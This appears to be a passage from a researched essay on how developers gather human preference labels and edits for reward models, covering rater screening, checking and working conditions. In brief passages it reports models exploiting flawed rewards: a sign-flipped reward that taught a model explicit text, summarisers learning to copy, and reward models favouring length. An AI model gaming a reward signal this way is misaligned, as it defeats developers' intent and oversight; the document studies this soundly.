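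It's hard to know how much of this comes from the format, because different people gave the scores and made the comparisons. Raters disagree even when they're doing the same task. In the comparison task, a fourth rater matched the combined verdict of the other three only 62.7 percent of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two verdicts was "equal". The inconsistent pairs also tended to have closer scores, so many of them were probably near-ties.

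Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters attend to different qualities when scoring responses than when comparing them, but their examples don't establish a pattern. In their summary, raters scored dense responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. But in an example they discuss in detail, the raters comparing responses liked one for its density, and the raters scoring it marked it down for being dense.

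They also used GPT-3.5-Turbo as a rater, and trained one reward model on its scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to new prompts, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the responses directly, the comparison-trained model's picks raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained model's picks raised it by 5.3. When people scored each response separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained model, too close to favour either. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of question may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

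HelpSteer2-Preference comes closer to isolating the effect of the format, because the same raters did both tasks. They first scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared the two. Their final preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, which suggests that much of the inconsistency in the Mechanical Turk study came from using different people for each task. But a rater who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 will feel some pressure to prefer the first, and the 0.90 comes from averaged labels with outliers removed. The true effect of the format probably lies between the two studies' results.

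Comparisons picked up differences that the scores missed. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, raters still preferred one overall in 45.5 percent of pairs. On a five-point scale, two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is a little better. These missed differences may be why preferences calculated from scores worked poorly in the researchers' early training experiments.

Neither scores nor comparisons were clearly better for training a reward model, though. A model trained to predict helpfulness scores reached 93.0 percent on RewardBench, compared with 92.7 for the best model trained only on comparisons. Training the score-trained model further on comparisons raised its result to 93.7. A score-trained model also lets a developer select every response predicted to earn a 4 out of 4, whereas one of NVIDIA's comparison-trained models gave numbers from −33.5 to about 2.7, with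 no fixed mark for a good response. Collecting both seems best if the budget allows, with comparisons as the main training signal where small differences matter.

### Choosing the opponents

A rater can only choose between the responses on offer, so the developer's selection of responses limits what a model can learn from the label. Meta made the responses in each pair less alike by sampling them from two variants of its model and varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the two responses always came from different models, drawn from a pool of 17 ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters.

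Pairing responses from different models gives raters plenty of contrast, but it can also teach the reward model to recognise a writing style. If one model is usually more accurate and also often uses bullet points, the reward model may learn to reward bullet points. Pairing responses from a single model avoids much of this problem, but raters may see two versions of the same answer.

The age of the responses also matters. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest chat models to produce new responses before each round of training. As the language model improves, its responses change, and a reward model trained only on older ones can quickly become less accurate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also recommends data from the current family of models, but says the need for it is "not well documented" and cites developers' experience with repeated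 rounds.

Old data can still be useful, however. Meta started with public datasets containing other models' responses and kept them in the mixture after collecting its own data, because it saw no harm from them and thought they might help the reward model generalise. A developer with a limited budget can reasonably start with public comparisons and spend its money on fresh responses from the model it is about to train.

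Next comes the question of how close the contest should be. *Llama 2* gives the reward models' accuracy for each level of preference strength, with each model tested on its own kind of data:

| Rater's label | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

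Raters also agreed more often on the clearer pairs. Meta argues that accuracy on these pairs matters most for improving the chat model. Experiments by Chittepu and colleagues also suggest that getting more weak preferences right but more strong ones wrong could make the model's own responses worse.

A dataset of only obvious comparisons would be wasteful. If a reward model already gives the chosen response a 95 percent chance of winning, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score difference is only a twentieth of its maximum. The most useful comparisons are those that a careful person can decide but the current reward model can't. A developer could find them by looking for pairs of responses with similar scores, but many of those pairs will be real near-ties, so the developer should pay for several raters on each.

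A comparison between two similarly good responses can still miss what people want. Suppose a developer samples five answers to the ibuprofen question, and all five are confident and detailed but none mentions or asks which tablets the user takes. A rater can pick the best organised answer but can't show that they would rather be asked. Community Alignment (2025) tackled this kind of problem by deliberately varying the candidate responses. For the ibuprofen question, the candidates might be a short warning, a detailed list of drug classes and a reply that begins with a question. The drawback is that the current model may almost never write some of these responses by itself, which conflicts with the advice to collect judgements on its usual output. Using ordinary samples for most comparisons, and varied sets for questions where people plausibly want different things, would limit this conflict.

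### What appears on the screen

The order of the responses can affect the choice. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2 won 41.6 percent of the comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues offer two possible reasons: stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often, or raters may favour the response they read last. The separate helpfulness scores leaned towards Response 2 by about the same amount, which fits with stronger models in that position. But reading order could also have affected those scores, because the raters could see both responses when they gave them.

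If the order of the responses is random, a rater's habit of preferring the last one can't systematically help one model, although it still makes individual labels less reliable. When several people judge the same pair, it's better to show half of them the reverse order. A preference for position then appears as disagreement, whereas raters who all see the same order may agree only because they prefer the same position.

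Many screens also have a box for the rater's reasons. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA asked raters to explain each choice in one or two sentences. If a rater wrote "A is more thorough and confirms that the drug is safe" about the ibuprofen pair, a reviewer would see immediately that the rater had believed the false claim.

These explanations have been less useful as training data. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out a rater's reasoning before naming the better response. It scored 88.1 percent on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0 percent. The experiment used fewer than 7,000 pairs and free-form explanations, so a larger set with more structured reasons might do better. For now, explanations are worth collecting because they help developers check labels and understand disagreements. A developer could save time by asking for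 them on only a sample of tasks.

The layout of the screen has received much less attention. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six trained raters at Google who had spent at least six months judging summaries. On the old screen, the raters picked the best of five summaries. The researchers interviewed them about the screen's faults and then built a new one that was easier to read. Clicking a word on the new screen highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries. The task also changed, and raters now ranked as many of the top summaries as they wished. Each screen had its own 500 documents, and three raters judged the summaries of each document.

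Agreement on the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 with the old screen to 0.46 with the new one, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters also took longer. The study can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the harder ranking task, and raters were familiar with the old screen but not the new one. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 judgements on the new screen, so lack of practice probably explains some of the drop. Asking for a ranking may make even the top choice less reliable, which is a reason to be careful with rankings, but the result isn't evidence against highlighting.

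The raters' praise for the highlighting is also weak evidence that it helps. All six said it was useful, yet one never used it and another accounted for 509 of the 1,836 highlighted words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel they have to compliment a tool their employer has built. Records of what raters did were more informative. How often raters changed their top choice before submitting was significantly related to how much they agreed with one another. A developer could therefore log these changes to get a rough measure of doubt without asking raters another question.

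## What does rewriting a response add to ranking it?

Even in a well-designed comparison, every response may be poor. The preference pair records only which response is better, so it doesn't show whether both are poor or both are excellent.

By rewriting a response, a rater can show a language model what a good one looks like, which the model needs if it almost never writes one itself. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. Ranking bad responses can still help, because many choices of the less bad response can teach a reward model that a false reassurance is worse than a vague warning, and reinforcement learning can then take the language model beyond the responses that raters saw. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) therefore go too far in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* when they argue that asking someone to choose between two undesirable responses doesn't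 improve a model.

### The ibuprofen response, rewritten

Response B, the short warning, is better than A with its false reassurance, but it could still be improved. It doesn't say which blood-pressure medicines can harm the kidneys when combined with ibuprofen. A user who never answers B's question won't find out whether the warning applies to them. The rater could fix this by adding four words, shown here in bold:

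> Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood-pressure medicines. Taken with certain of them, **especially diuretics ("water tablets")**, it can also harm the kidneys. Which tablets do you take? It's best to check with a pharmacist or doctor before your first dose.

The rater has now put three responses in order, with edited B first, then B, then A. This gives three preference pairs.

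| Chosen | Rejected | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Edited B | B | The mention of diuretics |
| B | A | The false claim, the warning, the question, length and tone |
| Edited B | A | All of the above |

The developer can also use the question and edited B as a demonstration in supervised training, where the language model learns to imitate the text.

As with any ranking, these overlapping pairs provide less information than three separate judgements, and they can cause overfitting if training treats them as independent. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA project that collected human feedback and edits, kept pairs with the same edited response in the same batch. Its reward model did slightly better on held-out data as a result.

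A rater's mistake does more damage in a rewrite than in a ranking. A rater who believes the false claim in response A might edit A and rank the new version first. Two of the three pairs would then teach the reward model to prefer a dangerous reassurance to a correct warning, and the language model would learn to copy the reassurance directly.

### When the best response isn't good enough

A ranking alone doesn't show which prompts need a rewritten response. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese developer Baichuan finds them. Baichuan samples five responses to each prompt from its three best models, and an AI rater removes prompts whose responses all score highly or score about the same. Human raters rank the responses to the remaining prompts, score each response for helpfulness, fluency and safety, and highlight factual or logical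 errors, which they explain in a note. If every response to a prompt scores low, raters modify a response until it meets the required standard.

Baichuan also uses the scores to train its reward model, by adding a term to the usual loss:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + α × [(r(chosen) − s(chosen))² + (r(rejected) − s(rejected))²]

Here s is the rater's score for a response, put on a standard scale, and α sets how much the scores count. Without the second term, the gap between a perfect response and a bad one could be smaller than the gap between two bad ones. Lin and colleagues report that adding this term made the reward model more robust. But a low score only shows that a response is bad, not how to improve it, which a rewrite does.

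For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA selected almost the opposite cases for editing, leaving out responses that most raters had called "perfectly helpful" or "not helpful". Wang and colleagues reasoned that a perfect response leaves nothing to improve, while an unhelpful one needs rewriting entirely. The edits therefore cover the middle of the range. NVIDIA got no edits where both candidates were unhelpful, which is also where a ranking is least useful.

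Lin and colleagues say it is unrealistic and uneconomical to expect raters to write a high-quality response from scratch every time a task needs expertise or creativity. Baichuan instead collects good published texts, such as essays, and has a model write prompts that those texts would answer.

Dropping prompts with bad responses can leave too few difficult prompts in the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the successors to Llama 2, describes using an AI rater to filter coding examples, keeping only those with full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark results fell at first because the filter had mostly removed examples with difficult prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

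For image tasks, Meta let raters edit the chosen response but made editing optional, because of a trade-off between volume and quality. This saves time but probably biases the sample toward easy edits, since raters have a reason to fix a wrong date and leave a muddled argument alone.

### Feedback first, then the edit

HelpSteer3 provides evidence that raters avoid difficult edits. Three to five raters each wrote two to ten sentences of feedback on a response, beginning with a verdict on how helpful the response was. NVIDIA kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most, because outliers were usually mistaken. A separate group of raters then edited the response to address the feedback and summarized their changes. The final dataset has 14,461 edited responses, with an average of 2.3 comments each.

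Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. In a sample of these disagreements that the researchers inspected, the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. Wang and colleagues blame the incentives, since pointing out a serious problem is easy for the commenter, but the editor has to fix it. For 3,274 general and scientific responses, the dataset includes both a bad edit and a good one from a later attempt. The bad edits shortened the response by an average of 122 characters, while the good ones lengthened it by 33, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it.

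"Good" here means that the edit followed the feedback, which doesn't always make the response more useful. In one example, the user's entire prompt was "Tourism marriage", and a rater had complained that a point about unique experiences was generic. The good edit only removed that point. The bad edit also cut a point about the local economy and added advice about the legal side of marrying abroad. Some users would surely prefer the bad edit. Tying edits to feedback makes them easier to check, but a developer who wants to know whether an edit improved the response should also show the original and the edit to someone who doesn't know which is which.

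NVIDIA used the data to train two models that work while a chatbot is answering. One writes feedback on a draft, and the other uses the feedback to edit the draft. On Arena Hard, the benchmark scored by an AI rater, this raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model's score rose from 85.0 to 87.0, with each score uncertain by about 1.5 points. Generating more drafts and more feedback raised the stronger model's score to 92.7.

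The results were less decisive when NVIDIA's in-house raters compared this scaled-up system with the stronger model on its own. On the 44 prompts that gave usable results, the system was better 16 times, worse 7 times and about the same 21 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would still occur about one time in eleven.

Feedback seems to matter for difficult prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained an editing model on the same edits without the feedback, it scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for the equivalent model with feedback. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without feedback did better, scoring 67.4 compared with 64.4. The Arena Hard gap is within the range of uncertainty, so it is only a hint. It is plausible, though, because a model can learn general polish by imitating edits, but improving an answer to a hard coding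 question requires someone to identify what is wrong.

### Why a small change can be informative

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that ordinary preference pairs are hard to learn from because the two responses differ in so many ways. The mathematics of the reward model supports them, at least in part. Its last layer calculates a score as r = w · h, where h is the list of numbers with which the model represents the prompt and response, and w is a list of weights. After one preference pair, training moves the weights in this direction:

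(1 − p) × [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

Here p is the probability the model had given to the rater's choice. Whatever the two responses have in common cancels out. When B beats A, the weights shift on everything that separates them, including length, tone and the question at the end, and the reward model needs many other pairs to isolate the false claim as the reason for the choice. When edited B beats B, the mention of diuretics is almost the only difference to learn from.

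The small edit also gives a larger 1 − p at first. With the invented scores of 1.6 for B and 0.4 for A, 1 − p is 0.23 when B wins. A reward model that hasn't learned to value the mention of diuretics might score edited B at 1.7, so 1 − p would be 0.48 when edited B is preferred to B. But this larger value multiplies a much smaller difference in h, so the overall change to the weights may still be small. The model's deeper layers change too, and they may not represent "mentions diuretics" separately from "contains a technical word".

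Supervised training doesn't have this advantage, because the language model learns to reproduce every token of the edited response, including the ones the editor left alone. NVIDIA's first editing model returned about 30 percent of responses unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. Copying lowered the loss because human editors had kept most of the original text. NVIDIA then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged responses, and using it in reinforcement learning stopped the editing model from returning responses unchanged.

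### What professional writers changed

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied small edits in creative writing. They took passages from publications such as the *New Yorker*, had a model turn each into a writing instruction, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B respond to it. Eighteen people with formal training in creative writing then made 8,035 edits to the 1,057 resulting paragraphs.

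The writers labelled each edit with one of seven faults, which the researchers had derived from an earlier trial with eight writers. Awkward wording made up 28 percent of edits, poor sentence structure 20 percent, unnecessary explanation 18 percent and clichés 17 percent. The others were overblown prose, a lack of specific detail and inconsistent tenses. All three models had a similar mix of faults. In 74 percent of edits the writer replaced a passage with one of similar length, so most changes were local, like the one to the ibuprofen response.

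The researchers then showed writers three unlabeled versions of a paragraph: the model's original, one edited by a writer, and one edited by a model that had seen examples of the writers' work. Across 600 rankings, the writer-edited versions had an average rank of about 1.5, the model-edited versions 1.99, and the originals 2.51. Writers ranked the writer-edited version first 65 percent of the time.

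In half of these tests, the model rewrote passages that a human writer had marked as faulty, and in the other half it had to find the faults itself. Its average rank was the same in both cases, which suggests that the writers' replacements were more valuable than their marks, at least for style. A developer who saves money by asking raters only to highlight errors, and has a model fix them, may lose much of the benefit of rewriting.

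Chakrabarty and colleagues left training on the edits to later work, so their experiment doesn't show that edited pairs train better reward models than ordinary pairs do. They say that closely matched pairs improve agreement, and the writers did agree moderately, with a score of 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the writers ranked only versions of the same paragraph, so the experiment has no score for unrelated responses to compare with this one. A fair test would spend the same number of paid hours on rankings and on edits, train a reward model on each, and compare both models against judgements by people who had done neither task.

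The original or the model-edited version came first in 35 percent of the rankings, so a developer can't assume that an edited response will always rank above the original.

### Learning the editor instead of the edit

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and their edits varied a lot. One made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph, while the other two made about six. On a scale from 0 to 1, the passages they chose to edit overlapped by 0.57, but only by 0.23 when a match also required the same reason for the edit. All three objected to a line about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One replaced it with "The numbers stared back", another invented an image of numbers racing upwards, and the third deleted it.

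This variety does no harm if many people contribute, but five of the 18 writers edited 598 of the paragraphs, more than half. The researchers recruited all 18 through mailing lists for creative writing degrees, and all were aged 26 to 35. Twelve of them later judged the edits, though never on paragraphs they had worked on. The rankings therefore show that people from one literary culture like each other's changes, and a reward model trained on these edits could learn that culture's taste as if it were general quality.

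Some edits also add details for which the model had no source. In one case, the instruction was to describe regular meals with a father at a restaurant, and the writer added that the mother had died two years earlier. This improves a story, but a model that learns to add vivid, specific details may also invent them when a user asks about a drug or a court case. Edits for specificity are therefore better kept to fiction unless the details come from the prompt or a source.

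A rewrite can also be so unlike the model's own writing that the reward model learns to recognise human prose. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15 percent of the models' paragraphs, far more often than in the published ones. A reward model could score many edited pairs correctly by penalising that word and a few others. The language model would then learn to avoid those words and might start using new clichés. Light edits reduce this risk because most of the text still comes from the model. Editing fresh responses from the current version of the model can reduce it further.

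HelpSteer3's edits changed the length of responses mainly in code. They made coding responses 782 characters longer on average, a 35 percent increase, probably because editors added comments and handled extra cases. In the general, scientific and multilingual parts, average length changed by less than 100 characters. A reward model trained on the coding edits could easily learn to prefer longer answers, a bias that raters often already have. Before training, a developer should check how often the edited response is the longer one in each type of task.

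### What it costs

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers $100 to edit 25 paragraphs averaging 205 words each, which typically took three hours. That is about seven minutes and $4 per paragraph. They paid for ranking by the hour and don't report how long each ranking took, so the time and cost of the two tasks can't be compared directly.

NVIDIA's totals give only a rough idea of how the costs of ranking and editing compare. Wang and colleagues released 40,476 ranked comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, nearly three times the number of edits from the same pool of prompts and responses. But three to five people rated each comparison, and three to five people wrote feedback before each edit. NVIDIA also excluded many responses from editing for reasons other than cost.

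A developer can work out the trade-off with a short timed trial. If ranking a pair takes three minutes (an invented figure) and editing the winner takes another seven, each edit takes longer than two more rankings. Editing is a poor use of that time when the model already writes good responses and raters only need to pick them out, but a much better one when the model keeps making the same mistake, because ranking more of its responses would add little.

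Ordinary users also edit responses, for example when they correct a draft email before sending it. These edits cost the developer nothing and come from the person who knows what the prompt meant. But they are hard to interpret, because a user may add a private fact that wasn't in the prompt, or send a bad draft unchanged when in a hurry. Wang and colleagues suggest a more structured approach for future research, in which a model writes several comments on its response and the user picks the ones they agree with. An editing model then makes only those changes, and the selected comments record the reason for each change.

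## Who does this work, and how is it checked?

The comparisons and edits described so far came mostly from paid raters, rather than from users correcting a chatbot's draft for their own purposes. These raters usually work as freelancers or for outside firms that sell rating services to developers. A developer can get to know a few dozen raters, but with several thousand it has to rely on tests, software and other raters to find out who is doing the job well.

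### From 40 raters to more than 10,000

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI. On average, each ranked the responses to more than 800 training prompts. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups among them were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent.

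Wang and colleagues report that more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries or regions worked on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference. The average rater contributed only about 19 to 32 of the judgements behind the released comparisons. More than half of the raters for general questions were in the United States, and over a third of those for code were in India or Egypt.

Commercial projects can be larger still, and those for OpenAI can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some of these contractors review others' work instead of rating responses. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам* that Mercor, one of the firms that supply these workers, hired about 30,000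 contractors in 2025, including doctors, lawyers and journalists. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Google doesn't publish how many AI workers it uses through contracting firms. The Nation (2025) gives an estimate of up to 12,000 across seven to ten firms, but the estimate comes from someone who works with raters at GlobalLogic.

### Screening

OpenAI wanted InstructGPT raters who would notice sensitive content and respond to it well. Candidates went through four tests:

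- They marked which prompts and responses were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers labelled the same texts and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
- They ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
- They wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
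- They named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team that covered many areas.

The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75 percent agreement on the first two tests and an average score of 6 on the third. The fourth test had no right answers. They used their own judgement to make the final selection from anonymised results.

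Agreement with the researchers measures both skill and shared taste. A candidate loses points for overlooking a racist insult, but also for liking shorter responses than the researchers do, which is only a difference in taste. Screening also did not clearly improve consistency, since OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with one another slightly more often than its screened raters did.

NVIDIA's vendors instead chose raters by their qualifications, requiring a relevant degree for scientific questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. A firm can check these for thousands of applicants, but a physics degree doesn't make someone a careful reader. For the riskiest subjects, NVIDIA avoided the problem by instructing raters in its guidelines to flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and leave it unrated, so the ibuprofen question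 would have produced no label.

Applicants don't always know what they are joining. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report that begins with a recruiter approaching a technical writer in Texas on LinkedIn about a vaguely titled job. Mercor didn't tell its contractors whose models they were training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, which relays New York Magazine.

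### Raters who rewarded copying

Much of OpenAI's care over raters in the InstructGPT project came from trouble in an earlier project. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive way, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters supplied by Scale AI picked the best of four candidate responses, so two people choosing at random would agree 25 percent of the time.

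Afterwards, two of the researchers labelled 100 of the items that five raters had each answered. An appendix gives the agreement rates:

| Who is compared | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The main text of the paper gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between researchers and raters, which contradicts the appendix. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it lists all three comparisons with their margins of error, and the figures in the main text could easily come from the wrong row. In both versions, the raters agreed with the researchers far less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

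After training on 60,000 human labels, the summarising models copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. Raters preferred their summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of articles, but liked the first three sentences of the original text even better.

Copying does keep a summary accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model made only supported claims in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation, which paraphrased more. The guidelines told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so raters had good reason to favour the copied summaries. But the researchers also suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copied sentences because it was quicker, and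 they admit that they failed to catch this.

Later results support this suspicion for Reddit posts but weaken it for news articles. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues asked more closely supervised raters to judge summaries of both. These raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did poorly. In 2019, raters had preferred the first three sentences of a post to its human-written summary 97 percent of the time. The 2020 project had filtered its posts and summaries for quality, which probably explains some but not all of this reversal.

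In 2019, Scale AI checked its raters by mixing test items in with the real work. To make these items, it had a small group of trusted raters label a large number of examples and kept those on which several of them agreed. Freelancers who did badly on the tests lost access to the task. But the test items all came from the original model, so as training changed the style of the real responses, an observant rater could tell which items were tests. The reward model was also being trained while the raters worked, so some of a poor rater's labels might already have been used by the time Scale AI identified that person. And if the trusted raters themselves favoured copied sentences, other raters who did the same would have passed the tests.

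Raters also had no way to raise an alarm. A programming error reversed the reward, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which the guidelines told raters to rate very low. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop training, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

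### What OpenAI did differently in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches and trained models between batches, which gave them time to find problems. They compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few raters before writing guidelines for the rest.

New raters started with paid training. For some pairs, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by skimming, although the speed requirement still limited how careful they could be. OpenAI gave raters a shared chat room and office hours for questions, held occasional video calls to discuss disagreements, and dismissed the weakest raters.

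The task also changed so that raters first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they thought it meant. Stiennon and colleagues found that this exposed ambiguities a rater who had already read the post might miss. It also prevented raters from starting by looking for copied sentences.

These raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, which the 2019 raters had not come close to doing. Nobody can tell which change was responsible, because OpenAI made them all together and also used different models. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good "according to our judgments", and they selected and trained raters to share those judgements. The raters' agreement with the researchers therefore shows that the training worked, but not that Reddit users would have chosen the same summaries.

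### Checking thousands of raters

Test items with known answers are still an obvious way to check a large workforce. The ibuprofen pair would make a good test item because medical guidance settles which response is better, and the firm can show the rater that guidance afterwards. A choice between a warm response and a terse one would make a bad test item unless the guidelines say which to prefer.

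Short tests easily miss people who are careless only some of the time. Suppose (with invented figures) that a firm requires eight correct answers out of ten. A careful rater who gets 90 percent of items right has a 93 percent chance of passing, and someone who picks at random between two responses has about a 5 percent chance. But a rater who is careful on half of the items and guesses on the rest has a 38 percent chance. If the firm uses 50 items and requires 40 correct answers, that rater's chance falls to 8 percent, while the careful rater's rises to 99 percent. A 50-item test is practical for someone who will rank responses to hundreds of prompts, but the average rater on HelpSteer3-Preference contributed fewer than 50 judgements to the released dataset.

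Testing raters also costs money, because the firm pays for answers it won't use for training and throws away the work of people who fail. Ziegler and colleagues say that in a short project this can easily cost more than the useful labels. A firm can spread the expense across projects by reusing reliable raters.

Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20 percent of each rater's comparisons from a pool that other raters also judged. They used these shared comparisons to measure agreement and to calibrate raters by showing them where they differed from others. They also had raters repeatedly compare summaries from a baseline model with summaries written by people. If raters' standards had drifted, the baseline's win rate would have changed, but it stayed roughly constant. This check would miss two raters drifting in opposite directions.

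When several people judge every pair, a developer can look for judgements that differ from the rest. NVIDIA keeps only the three most similar judgements, which removes careless answers but can also remove the best-informed one. For HelpSteer3-Preference, it also discarded a pair if even those three were more than two steps apart on its scale. Suppose a project that did rate medical questions gave the ibuprofen pair to four people. Three believe A's false claim, and two of them mark A as slightly better while the other marks it as better. The fourth, a pharmacist, marks B as much better. NVIDIA's rule would drop the pharmacist's judgement and record A as slightly better. Before deleting a lone strong vote, a developer should have someone read the explanation attached to it.

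Some evidence suggests that developers can discard too much data. When Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI left out the raters who agreed least with the researchers, the reward model didn't improve, and leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse. OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest raters, so the result doesn't mean that a project can keep every rater.

On the OpenAI projects that Cox investigated, some contractors review the work of others. A second reader can notice a false claim or an empty explanation that a test item would never cover. But reviewers who come from the same pool and follow the same guidelines can miss the same errors as the first rater. Firms also track how long raters take. Several of the vendors described below give raters an estimated time for each task, and OpenAI's reviewers treat very fast work as suspicious.

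### Pay, waiting and deadlines

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said their employer paid them for time without tasks. Someone on the median wage and hours who waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn just under $12 for each hour at the computer.

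More than half of respondents who had an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 percent of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Some raters of AI responses were frustrated that they couldn't give more detailed feedback.

The organisers tested the survey on union members and then shared it through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The respondents had many jobs, including search quality rating, so the figures aren't for preference raters alone. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report the share of independent contractors inconsistently, as 19 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The survey is good evidence that low pay and short deadlines exist in this industry in the United States, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

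In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says that workers on data platforms largely train themselves, in their own time and at their own expense. OpenAI's training in 2020 was better for workers because it was paid. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who averaged 22.7 hours of work a week, 7.8 of them unpaid.

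According to an extract on Slashdot, ten of Google's raters told the Guardian that they worked isolated from one another, faced increasingly tight deadlines and feared that the product wasn't safe for users. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in at least two rounds of layoffs within a month. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that at least seven staffing firms also supply workers to GlobalLogic, so people on the same project can have different employers and benefits.

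Other accounts are more favourable. Most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's own survey said that they enjoyed the work and that the pay was fair, but fewer than half of the contractors answered. According to Wang and colleagues, Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs and has an anonymous hotline for complaints. They say the company Translated makes sure that active raters earn at least their local minimum wage, limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for work, and lets raters appeal against bad reviews. Wang and colleagues describe these policies as a customer, and they give no wage figures or results from the raters themselves.

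Specialists can earn far more. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But that rate doesn't show how many hours of work a lawyer will get, and Futurism reports that Mercor's contracts often end abruptly. It also reports that in November some contractors accused the company of dismissing them and then offering them another project at a much lower rate.

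### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, Mercor disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems through an attack connected to LiteLLM, an open-source software project. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

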